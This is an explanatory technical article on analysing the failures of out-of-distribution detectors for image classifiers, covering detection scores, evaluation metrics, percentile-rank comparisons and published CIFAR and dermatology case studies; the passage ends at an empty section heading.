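# Failure analysis of out-of-distribution detectors: which outliers are accepted as known classes, and why

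## What an out-of-distribution detector measures and when it misses

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning model learned to distinguish. A classifier for ten kinds of animal and vehicle will eventually receive a photograph of an apple, and its operators would usually rather send that photograph to a person, or leave it unlabelled, than have it labelled "frog". Researchers call inputs from the known classes in-distribution (ID) and all others out-of-distribution, or outliers. An OOD detector, added to the classifier, sorts inputs into these two groups. A missed outlier is one that the detector sorts into the ID group. Failure analysis examines which images are missed, which known classes they are mistaken for, and what in the image or the network caused the error.

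*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) uses a strict definition of an outlier image, which must contain no object from any known class, even in the background. Many published test sets include images that break this rule, a defect researchers call contamination.

### Why a classifier always names a class

A classifier works from a closed list. For an input $x$ and each of its $K$ classes it computes a real number, the logit $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

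$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A softmax classifier has no output for "none of these", so it divides all the probability for an image of an apple among the classes it knows, such as frogs and ships. The split is seldom even enough to signal a problem, because the exponential in the softmax turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, and its average confidence in its top digit was 91%.

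Suppose a classifier with three classes, dog, cat and truck, is given a photograph of a fox and produces the logits 5, 2 and −1. Softmax exponentiates these to get about 148.4, 7.4 and 0.4, which sum to 156.2, so "dog" gets a probability of 148.4 / 156.2, or 95.0%. If a photograph of a dog produces the logits 9, 6 and 3, "dog" also gets 95.0%, because raising every logit by 4 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both photographs.

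### Three scores

A detector consists of a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$. It accepts $x$ as in-distribution (ID) if $S(x) \ge \tau$ and flags it otherwise, so a higher score means that $x$ is more like the known classes. Most of the research proposes choices of $S$.

The oldest and simplest choice in this literature is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced as the baseline for later methods to beat:

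$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p(k \mid x)$$

This can still work despite the 91% confidence on noise, because a detector only needs to rank known inputs above outliers. A random digit got higher confidence than a random noise image about 90% of the time. The ranking does not help at all with the fox above.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall size of the logits. With the sign turned so that higher means ID, and with the method's temperature setting at 1, the energy score is

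$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

For the fox this gives log 156.2 = 5.05, and for the dog 9.05, so a threshold between them separates two images that MSP cannot tell apart. The two scores are related by $\log S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k f_k - S_{\text{energy}}$. Known classes tend to produce both a larger top logit and a larger energy score, so subtracting one from the other removes part of the signal. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier gave a CIFAR-10 test image a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a photographed house number 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

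Both scores use only the network's final output. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went one step further back, to the embedding $z$, the vector by which a network represents an input just before its final classification layer. (Their full method also draws on earlier layers; later work mostly uses the last one.) The procedure first averages the embeddings of the training images in each class to get a class mean $\mu_c$. It then pools the deviations from those means into a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much embeddings ordinarily vary in each direction. A new image gets minus its distance to the nearest class mean:

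$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

This is the Mahalanobis score. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where embeddings vary little. If embeddings vary independently with variance 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, a deviation of 2 adds 4 / 4 = 1 to the squared distance on the first axis and 4 / 0.25 = 16 on the second. Lee and colleagues argue for this score because softmax confidence can be high anywhere far from the boundary between classes, including regions with no training images. Softmax labels an embedding far out on the dog side of the boundary "dog" with near certainty, while the embedding's Mahalanobis score is very low. The method doesn't have this advantage when the fox's embedding falls in the middle of the dog embeddings.

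Two variants of the Mahalanobis detector recur in the later literature. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) introduces Relative Mahalanobis, which takes the distance to each class and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. Directions in which outliers and known classes look alike then roughly cancel. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) rescales every embedding to length 1 before computing means, covariance and distances.

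These formulas are still central to the field. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 detectors. Five use only the logits, ten use the embeddings, four clip activations or prune weights before computing the logits, and two combine embeddings with logits.

### The threshold and the two summary numbers

Researchers usually set the threshold without using outliers. They choose the share of ID inputs that the detector must accept, nearly always 95%. At 95%, the threshold is the 5th percentile of the ID scores.

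Suppose twenty ID test images get these scores, in order: 0.41, 0.58, 0.63, 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.81, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99. Accepting 95% means accepting nineteen and rejecting the lowest, so the threshold is 0.58. If five outliers score 0.30, 0.45, 0.52, 0.71 and 0.96, the detector accepts the last two. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance of ID inputs, is the share of outliers accepted at this threshold, so lower is better. Here it is 2/5, or 40%.

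The other common metric, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is computed without a threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random outlier, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Twenty ID images and five outliers make 100 pairs. The outlier at 0.30 scores below all twenty ID images, those at 0.45 and 0.52 score below nineteen each, the one at 0.71 scores below sixteen, and the one at 0.96 scores below five. The ID image therefore scores higher in 79 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 79%.

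FPR@95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images. If the second-lowest ID score were 0.44 instead of 0.58, the threshold would drop with it, two more outliers would be accepted, and FPR@95 would double to 80%, while AUROC would fall only from 79% to 77%. In a real test set, a shift like this takes a group of images rather than one. The ImageNet benchmark in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has 45,000 ID test images, so the threshold depends on roughly the 2,250 with the lowest scores, where odd or mislabelled pictures are most likely to be found. An outlier can therefore count as missed partly because of bad ID images.

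FPR@95 and AUROC can also favor different detectors. On the CIFAR-10 classifier of Liu and colleagues, replacing MSP with the energy score cut the average FPR@95 over six outlier sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. On one of the six, house numbers, FPR@95 fell from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC also fell slightly, from 91.9% to 91.0%, because the energy score did better around the threshold that FPR@95 uses and worse at some other thresholds.

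FPR@95 values from different papers may not be comparable, because the name covers two quantities. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as above, as the chance that an outlier is accepted as ID. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. In the toy example, catching 95% of five outliers means catching all five, which requires a threshold above 0.96. Fifteen of the 20 ID images fall below that threshold, so FPR@95 is 75% under this definition, compared with 40% under the first. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two definitions without explanation. AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive.

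### New classes, new conditions, and how far away an outlier is

An input can differ from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, the class is new, as when a CIFAR-10 classifier receives an image of an apple. Under covariate shift, the class is known but its appearance has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes covariate shift as a change in $P(x)$, the distribution of images, that leaves $P(y \mid x)$, the correct label for a given image, unchanged. Semantic shift introduces labels that had probability zero in training.

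If an outlier is defined as an input from no known class, only semantic shift produces outliers. A blurry dog is still a dog, so a detector that flags it has made an error. *COOkeD* (2025) argues that the classifier should be able to classify such images. Yang and colleagues describe a rival approach, failure detection, in which an image counts as in-distribution only if the classifier labels it correctly. Under this approach, the detector should flag a night-time car that the classifier labels "truck". An analysis of missed outliers depends on the first definition, because under the second the set of outliers changes with every new classifier.

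The distinction between semantic and covariate shift is also less clear than the formulas suggest. Yang and colleagues consider a classifier with two classes, dog and vehicle. A cat belongs to a new class, so it is a semantic shift. But the network may have learned to separate animals from vehicles in general, in which case a cat is just an unusual-looking animal, and the shift is covariate. The training labels are consistent with both, so they can't be used to tell whether the network learned to recognize dogs or animals.

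Researchers divide outliers into near-OOD, which are close to the known classes in meaning or appearance, and far-OOD, which are far from them. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) gives CIFAR-10 images as near-OOD and photographs of house numbers as far-OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. The best AUROC before that paper was around 85% for the CIFAR-10 images and close to 99% for the house numbers.

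No single rule separates near-OOD from far-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues sort the outlier sets for CIFAR by content, with pictures of objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet-1K's thousand classes cover so much that they could not sort its outlier sets this way, so they sorted by how well existing detectors did, which put photographs from the nature site iNaturalist in the far group. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet because of how they made the groups, whereas on CIFAR this is a finding. In *COOkeD*, near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD sets also differ in covariates such as style or image quality. By that criterion, some of the success on far-OOD could come from detectors reacting to how a picture looks rather than to its unfamiliar class.

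### What the average leaves out

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 outliers, 100 from each of ten unknown classes, and three detectors each have an FPR@95 of 20%. The first accepts every fox and coyote but no other outliers. The second accepts every seal and mushroom but no other outliers, so it shares no misses with the first. The third accepts 20 images from each class. The FPR@95 does not show that the first detector has a serious problem if it is deployed near foxes, and fixing that problem is unlikely to help the third detector.

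Because the first two detectors have no misses in common, an operator could catch all 1,000 outliers by flagging an image whenever either detector flags it. This would reject at most 10% of ID images, since each detector rejects 5%. If both had missed the same 200 images, the second detector would have caught no additional outliers.

Detectors that share no misses are an extreme case, made up here for clarity, but detectors whose misses only partly overlap are well documented. *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2022) ran the same kind of score on several networks and shows scenery photographs that only one network identified as outliers. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) plots different scores for the same images against one another and finds that a boundary using several scores separates ID images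 from outliers better than any single score. Its three example scores favour this result because they were picked for their weak correlation. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports a more typical case. Its new signal has a rank correlation of up to 0.83 with existing scores, which is high, but adding it still improved near-OOD AUROC in every combination of 18 detectors and seven networks it tried.

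Two detectors can disagree about an image even when their thresholds are the same. Bitterwolf and colleagues used MSP with two ImageNet classifiers, a Vision Transformer and an older, weaker ResNet-50. For both, accepting 95% of ID images put the threshold at a confidence of 38%. One photograph that the test set counted as an outlier showed an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is one of ImageNet's thousand classes. The Vision Transformer recognised the pole with a confidence above 38%, which the test recorded as a miss, while the ResNet-50 stayed below the threshold and was credited with a success.

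## How missed outliers are listed and two models compared by percentile rank

Analysts have to open the images to find details like the pole in the desert photograph, because an FPR@95 figure only summarizes the errors. A detector that misses 20% of 10,000 outliers leaves 2,000 images to open, so analysts sort the misses first. To see what a newer model changed, they also need a scale on which an image's positions under the two models are comparable.

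### From scores to a list of misses

The procedure has six steps.

1. Score every outlier in the test set.
2. Sort the outliers by score, so that the one most like the known classes comes first.
3. Cut the list at the detector's threshold. The outliers above the cut are the missed ones.
4. Beside each miss, write its true class and the known class that the network chose for it.
5. Retrieve the ID images whose embeddings are closest to the outlier's embedding.
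6. Group the misses by pair of classes, such as "fox taken for dog", and count each pair.

The class in step 4 depends on the score. For MSP, it is the class with the highest softmax probability, and for the Mahalanobis score, it is the class with the nearest mean. These can differ, so a list should state which one it records. Analysts divide each count in step 6 by the total number of outliers in that class, because missing 20 seals out of 40 is a worse result than missing 30 foxes out of 300.

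Step 5 often explains a miss that makes no sense on its own. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built a tool, *OoDAnalyzer*, around this comparison because the machine-learning experts and doctors they worked with found many outliers hard to confirm without similar training images beside them. The tool represents each image by a vector from a deep network and places images with similar vectors next to each other on a grid, which can show training and test images together. In one case, a classifier of dogs and cats did badly on new photographs, and the cause puzzled the team for several weeks. One expert looked at the training images closest to a white dog that the classifier had labelled "cat", and all of them were white cats. The training set held only light-coloured cats and dark-coloured dogs, so the classifier could tell them apart by colour alone. A heat map of the image regions behind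 the prediction supported this explanation, as it highlighted the dog's white body rather than the head, which usually decides the label.

Chen and colleagues count the white dog as out-of-distribution, but under the definition used here it is an in-distribution image with covariate shift. Retrieving neighbours works the same way for a true outlier. Its weakness is that the results can depend on the network used to compute the distances. Neighbours from the failing classifier's embedding show which images that classifier represents as similar, but another network's embedding may give different neighbours for the same image.

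### How hard the two classes are to tell apart

A count of leopards taken for dogs leaves the cause open. The two may be hard to distinguish in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, or the network may have failed to learn a difference that is there to be learned. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a measure of the difficulty itself, which they call confusion log probability (CLP). They train $N$ classifiers on the known classes and the outlier classes together, so that every outlier class has an output of its own. For a test image $x$, they average the probability that the classifiers give to class $k$:

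$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat{p}^{\,j}(k \mid x)$$

They then add up these probabilities over the known classes $C_{\text{in}}$, average over a set $D$ of outliers, and take the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{CLP}(D) = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

CLP is the logarithm of the average probability of mistaking one of these outliers for any known class. It is near 0 when that probability is near 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls, so a high CLP indicates near-OOD outliers.

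The classifiers used to compute CLP are trained on labelled examples of the outliers, which a detector normally lacks. Winkens and colleagues trained five of them, identical except for their random starting weights, on 486 classes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers and scenery, and random noise. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, leopards have a CLP of −1.93 and oak trees −5.34. If the logarithms are natural, the classifiers gave leopard images an average probability of 14.5% of belonging to a CIFAR-10 class, and oak tree images 0.5%. This order is expected, because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs but no plants.

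CLP helps interpret a list of misses. If networks trained on labelled leopards still confuse them with cats and dogs, a detector trained without leopards will probably miss some too. A miss from a class with a very low CLP is more informative, because the other networks learned to tell that class from the known ones and the detector did not. For a single pair of outlier class and known class $k$, averaging $c_k(x)$ over the outlier class's images gives an expected confusion to compare with the count from step 6.

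The measure requires labelled outliers, so an operator can't compute it for inputs that nobody has foreseen. The classifiers are almost always right about very distant outliers, so the order of two such sets depends on how well calibrated some tiny probabilities are. Winkens and colleagues used the pairwise confusions to group classes by similarity. Most of the groups matched the researchers' own impression of what looks alike, but apples and oranges ended up closer to the house numbers than to the other CIFAR photographs.

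### Why ranks can be compared and scores cannot

An MSP score lies between 0 and 1, an energy score can be 7 or 11, and a Mahalanobis score is a negative number of any size. Two networks that use the same formula can also produce scores in different ranges. If one network's energy scores are all 3 higher than another's, for both ID images and outliers, the two networks accept and reject the same images at the 95% setting, but comparing raw scores would make the first network look worse on every outlier.

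In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) studied two groups of networks for photographs of skin conditions. They found that the groups' confidence values were calibrated differently, so results at one fixed threshold were not directly comparable. They instead compared the groups at thresholds that catch the same share of outliers. This makes the comparison fair, but each image's position then depends on which outliers are in the test set.

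The ID percentile rank uses the ID images as the scale instead. For an outlier $o$ and ID test images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

$$r(o) = \frac{\text{number of } x_i \text{ with } S(x_i) < S(o)}{n}$$

A rank of 92% means that the detector scores the outlier as more like the known classes than 92% of the real ID images. Adding 3 to every score, or making any other change that keeps the scores in order, does not change the rank.

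The rank also shows whether the detector misses the outlier. At the 95% setting, the detector rejects the 5% of ID images that score below the threshold. An accepted outlier scores higher than all of those images, so its rank is at least 5%, and the detector therefore rejects any outlier with a rank below 5%.

An outlier with a rank of exactly 5% scores between the highest rejected ID image and the lowest accepted one. In the toy example with twenty ID images, the threshold was at the top of this gap, 0.58, so the detector rejected two outliers in the gap, at 0.45 and 0.52. A threshold at the bottom of the gap, just above 0.41, would still accept 95% of ID images, but both outliers would count as missed. The rule "missed at 5% or more" follows this second convention. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the gap is normally so narrow that the choice hardly matters.

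FPR@95 is therefore the share of outliers with a rank of 5% or more. AUROC, the chance that a random ID image outscores a random outlier, follows from the same list. For one outlier $o$, the share of ID images that score higher is $1 - r(o)$, leaving ties aside. Averaging over $m$ outliers gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - r(o_j)\bigr) = 1 - \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean rank. The five outliers of the toy example have ranks of 0%, 5%, 5%, 20% and 75%. Their mean is 21%, and the AUROC was indeed 79%.

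Some analyses rank the outliers only against one another, which can show that foxes moved down the list relative to seals but not that the detector got better. If an outlier's rank is the percentage of the 1,000 outliers below it in the list, the ranks run from 0% to 99.9% in equal steps and average 49.95% for every model. That average would stay the same even if a model placed all 1,000 outliers below every ID image.

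### A constructed example

The following ranks are invented. They show how much an improved AUROC can leave unchanged.

| Outlier | Baseline rank | Improved rank | At the 95% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 90% | missed by both |
| B | 60% | 20% | missed by both |
| C | 30% | 3% | fixed |
| D | 4% | 3% | caught by both |
| E | 2% | 9% | new miss |
| Mean | 37.6% | 25% | |
| AUROC | 62.4% | 75% | |

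AUROC rises by 12.6 points, but FPR@95 stays at 60% because each model misses three of the five outliers. Outlier B's percentile rank falls from 60% to 20%, which accounts for 8 of the 12.6 points, but the detector still accepts it. The improved model now detects C but starts to miss E. The rank of outlier A, the hardest of the five, barely changes, so an operator who chose the new model for its AUROC would still accept images like it.

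### Two published lists

Winkens and colleagues published lists of this kind for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, to see what contrastive training fixes. Contrastive training teaches a network to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of one photograph, cropped or recoloured, and to keep different photographs apart even when they show the same class. Winkens and colleagues explain the benefit with a toy problem in which two classes differ along one axis and the outliers differ from both along another. Learning only to classify doesn't require representing the second axis, and a network trained that way has an AUROC of 67% on the toy problem. Contrastive training keeps that axis in the embedding and raises the AUROC to 100%.

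On the real images, AUROC rose from 81.3% to 92.9% and FPR@95 fell from 67.1% to 39.9%. The lists show the 12 worst mistakes of the baseline and the 12 worst of the improved network, and give every image's rank under both. Their ranks run in the opposite direction, with 0% for the outlier that looks most like a known class, so the ID ranks below are 100% minus the printed figure. (The paper's text defines the rank with the sign reversed, but the caption to the lists makes the direction clear.)

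| | Baseline's 12 worst | Improved network's 12 worst |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ID rank under the baseline | 99.5% | 80.5% |
| Mean ID rank under the improved network | 46.8% | 93.2% |
| Most common wrong class | frog, 10 of 12 | automobile, 8 of 12 |

The baseline mistook two willow trees, a forest, a crab, a lobster, a rabbit and several other animals for frogs. Resemblance doesn't explain the tree errors well, because oak trees have a low CLP. *Contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) suggests that classifiers assign outliers to classes whose features capture something other than what distinguishes the class, which would be consistent with mistaking both lobsters and trees for frogs. The improved network's errors are much easier for a person to understand. Ten of the 12 images show pickup trucks, buses or a streetcar, all mistaken for automobiles or trucks. Winkens and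 colleagues note that these pairs are also the hardest according to CLP.

Two images, one of cattle and one of a pickup truck, have an ID rank that rounds to 100% under both networks. They correspond to outlier A in the constructed example.

The paper states that the new network identifies most of the baseline's worst mistakes as outliers, but it counts an image as a relative success if its ID rank is below 50%. Eight of the baseline's 12 images meet that criterion. At the 95% setting, an image is detected only if its ID rank is below 5%. The lowest rank on either list, under either network, is 14%, for the forest under the new network, so both networks miss every image on both lists. Catching even the forest would require rejecting at least 14% of the ID images.

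The lists also cannot show which change to the training corrected the error on a given image. According to the paper, the baseline used neither contrastive training nor label smoothing. The improved network used both. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%, which makes the embeddings of each class cluster more tightly. In a separate comparison, label smoothing alone raised AUROC from 81.1% to 90.8%, and contrastive training alone raised it to 90.9%. Either change may therefore explain why the willow trees rank lower.

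### Why each model looks worst on its own list

On the baseline's list, the improved network has the lower ID rank for ten images and ties on two. On the improved network's list, the baseline has the lower rank for nine, ties on two and does worse on one. A reader who saw only one list would think that the improved network had either fixed nearly everything or done damage, depending on whether the list was the baseline's or its own.

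Much of this comes from the way the images were picked. An outlier's rank depends both on the image and on chance in training, such as the random starting weights. Winkens and colleagues measured the effect of chance by training each network five times. The baseline's AUROC varied by only 0.2 points between runs, but the standard deviation of a single outlier's rank averaged 20.7 points, compared with 10.6 points for the improved network. The top of a list from one run therefore holds images that are hard and that also ranked high partly by chance. The images remain hard under any other model, but the chance effects differ, so their ranks fall on average, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

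The effect can be large. Suppose two models are equally good, the mean rank is 19% under each, and their ranks are linearly related with a correlation of 0.5. Outliers whose ranks average 99% under the first model are 80 points above the mean, so their expected average under the second is 19 + 0.5 × 80 = 59%. A list of these outliers would show a 40-point improvement even though the models are equally good. ImageNet-O, a test set built from outliers that one network accepted, has the same bias against that network.

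Selection explains only part of the drops in rank in the lists of Winkens and colleagues. The mean rank on the baseline's list falls by 53 points when the improved network scores the same outliers, but the mean rank on the improved network's list falls by only 13 points when the baseline scores them. Two equally good and equally noisy models should show drops of similar size. Part of the difference is a real improvement, as the AUROC over all outliers confirms. Another part is probably due to the baseline's greater variation between runs, since more noise causes more regression to the mean.

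Printing both models' worst cases, as Winkens and colleagues did, at least makes the bias visible. A better remedy is to train the baseline twice, take the worst misses from run 1, and compare their ranks in run 2 with their ranks under the new model. Because run 2 was not used to choose the images, bad luck in run 1 no longer counts against the baseline. The images will still be hard for this kind of network, so the comparison measures how much the new model helps with the baseline's hard cases. Finding new misses on other images requires a separate search.

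### Counting fixes and new misses

A count over the whole test set avoids the selection problem, because nobody picks the images. Let $b$ be the number of outliers that the baseline misses and the new model catches, and $c$ the number that the baseline catches and the new model misses. Outliers that both models catch, or both miss, do not help to decide which model misses fewer. If the two had the same true miss rate, a fix and a new miss would be equally likely, like heads and tails. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether the split is more uneven than coin tosses would make it:

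$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance less than 5% of the time. In the constructed example, $b$ and $c$ are both 1, so the statistic is 0 despite the gain in AUROC. With 12 fixes and 4 new misses, it is 64/16 = 4.0, and the chance of a split at least that uneven is about 4.6%. However, the formula is an approximation that works poorly for small counts. The exact coin-toss probability for these 16 outliers is 7.7%, which is above the usual 5% limit.

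Two published FPR@95 values don't determine $b$ and $c$. At the rates Winkens and colleagues report, 67.1% and 39.9%, a baseline misses 6,710 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images and an improved network misses 3,990, so fixes exceed new misses by 2,720. There could be 2,720 fixes and no new misses, or as many as 6,010 fixes and 3,290 new misses, in which case the improved network would miss every outlier that the baseline caught. The true counts presumably lie well inside this range, but finding them requires a paired count.

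McNemar's test compares two particular trained networks. Because ranks move by 20 points between runs, a second pair trained by the same two methods could give noticeably different counts, so a claim about the methods needs several runs of each.

### How many images a class needs

Grouping misses by class leaves few images in each group. If a detector misses a share $p$ of $n$ outliers from one class, the standard error of that share, its typical distance from the true miss rate, is

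$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

The bound on the standard error holds because $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. Bitterwolf and colleagues report results class by class, and the classes in their outlier set average about 92 images. For a class of 92 images, the bound is 1/(2 × 9.59), or 5.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side, so a measured miss rate of 50% is compatible with true rates from roughly 40% to 60%. At a miss rate of 10%, the standard error is 3.1 points.

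Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than these figures suggest, because both are tested on the same easy and hard cases. With 12 fixes and 4 new misses among 92 images, the miss rate falls by 8.7 points, with a standard error of 4.3 points. The standard error would be up to 7.4 points if each model had been tested on its own 92 images. However, if each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 is tested at the 5% level, about five will appear to have changed even if the new model changed nothing.

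### A dermatology comparison without ranks

Roy and colleagues compared an improved detector with a baseline but did not print a percentile list. The networks learned 26 common skin conditions, along with some rare conditions as known outliers. The test outliers were 65 rare conditions that did not appear in training. The baseline was a group of five networks with a single "none of these" output. The improved detector combined five networks that had a separate output for each rare training condition and had started from two different kinds of pre-training. Its AUROC was 83.0%, compared with 76.4% for the baseline.

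To examine failures, they drew a scatter plot of every test outlier, with one detector's raw score on each axis and the density of the ID cases behind the points. The plot improves on a list of 12 because it covers the whole test set and needs no selection. They also showed five cases from it in detail. Both detectors missed two of these, the baseline did better on one, and the improved detector did better on two that they picked at random. They did not count the points in each region, so readers can see that the improved detector did worse on some outliers, but not how many. The five cases also do not show which kinds of condition are affected.

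The paper contains something close to a table of ranks. Dermatologists grouped the 65 conditions by the harm each could do if left untreated, and the paper reports the AUROC for each risk group against the same 1,192 ID cases. Subtracting each AUROC from 100% gives the group's mean ID rank.

| Risk if untreated | Outliers | Mean ID rank, baseline | Mean ID rank, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 64 | 18.4% | 10.8% |
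| Medium | 296 | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Low | 577 | 24.9% | 16.7% |

Weighted by the number of outliers, the two columns average 23.6% and 16.9%, consistent with the overall AUROCs to within rounding. The medium-risk group improved least, by 3.5 points. A decline in any single condition would be hard to detect, because the 937 test outliers average about 14 per condition, and the standard error of one condition's miss rate can reach 13 points.

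For the two darkest skin types on the scale that dermatologists use, AUROC rose from 77.3% to 94.3%, by far the largest gain of any group in the study. The group contained 28 ID cases and 18 outliers. Moving one outlier from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes AUROC by 5.6 points in a group this size, so three such moves could produce nearly all of the gain. Roy and colleagues caution that the sample is too small for confident conclusions.

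## CIFAR-10 and street-number images mistaken for CIFAR-100 classes

Fort and colleagues published an early and unusually detailed account of the outliers that a strong detector accepts. Their main result was a large gain in near-OOD detection. In an appendix, they show the worst remaining errors, each next to the in-distribution (ID) image whose representation in the network is most similar. A few of these apparent errors were correct decisions about mislabelled images.

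### The network and its results

The model was a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. It was trained to classify ImageNet-21k, a collection of labelled photographs in about 21,000 categories. It was then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, meaning that training continued on the new classes with all the network's weights free to change. CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution (ID) set. The outliers were the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and the 26,032 of Street View House Numbers (SVHN).

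The best version reached an AUROC of 96.2% on the CIFAR-10 outliers with the Mahalanobis score, up from a previous best of about 85%. MSP on the same network reached 92.1%. On SVHN, the Mahalanobis score reached 97.8%, slightly below the roughly 99% that other methods had already reached, so the improvement was limited to the harder CIFAR-10 outliers.

Pre-training on a large collection explains only part of the gain. A large convolutional network, pre-trained on the same images and almost equally accurate on CIFAR-100, reached 90.1%. Labels during pre-training also helped. A transformer pre-trained without labels reached 88.8% after fine-tuning, while one pre-trained with labels reached 93.1% when Fort and colleagues stopped its fine-tuning early to match the first transformer's accuracy.

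ImageNet-21k includes cats, dogs and trucks, so the network had seen objects like those in CIFAR-10 before fine-tuning. The CIFAR-10 images still count as outliers because the known classes are those of CIFAR-100. But the 96.2% result may not hold for objects that are also missing from the pre-training images.

### The worst misses and their nearest neighbours

To find the failures, Fort and colleagues took the outliers with the highest Mahalanobis scores and matched each to the CIFAR-100 image with the closest embedding. They also grouped the missed CIFAR-10 images by each outlier's label and the class of its nearest CIFAR-100 test image, and printed examples for vehicles and animals. The score depends on the nearest class mean, but the nearest image may belong to a different class, so these pairs show resemblance and may differ from the classifier's predictions.

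The two CIFAR-10 images at the top of the list were a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". Fox and kangaroo are CIFAR-100 classes, so the detector was right to accept these images and the test wrongly recorded two misses. The vehicle pairs include a similar case, a tractor labelled "truck", since tractor is also a CIFAR-100 class. These are examples of contamination caused by a wrong label rather than an overlooked object in the background.

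After the fox and kangaroo confusions, the next were automobiles and trucks, which the network matched to buses and streetcars. Fort and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10's "automobile" class and CIFAR-100's "bus" class both contain many vans. They found the same problem with CIFAR-10's trucks and CIFAR-100's pickup trucks, and the 32-by-32-pixel images make such vehicles even harder to tell apart. If "bus" includes vans, a van from CIFAR-10 is arguably not an outlier. The improved network of Winkens and colleagues confused much the same vehicles when the two data sets were swapped, which suggests that the confusion comes more from the data than from either network.

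The house numbers, by contrast, were mistaken for known classes because of visual similarity. The digits that looked most like known classes were 2s, 5s and 6s in wiggly lettering, some with a plastic-like filling, and their nearest CIFAR-100 images were worms. A "2" and a worm have a similar shape, but there is no wrong label or overlap in meaning. The last example resembled a cloud, which Fort and colleagues attributed to its deep blue background and low resolution. A far-OOD set can therefore contain individual images that closely resemble a known class.

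Fort and colleagues conclude that the errors make sense to a human. This is easy to check for the fox and the kangaroo. Visual resemblance is weaker evidence for the digits, because the closest match among thousands of CIFAR-100 images will probably share a shape or colour with almost any outlier. A fairer test would also show the nearest neighbours of digits that the detector correctly flagged as outliers. If those digits resembled their neighbours just as closely, the resemblance would not explain the misses.

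In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt several outlier sets to remove known classes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, they reclassified as ID 2,502 of the 10,000 test images in Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs of 200 kinds of object. But they described the classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as disjoint and kept all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as outliers, which would include the fox and the kangaroo.

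### How many misses the examples represent

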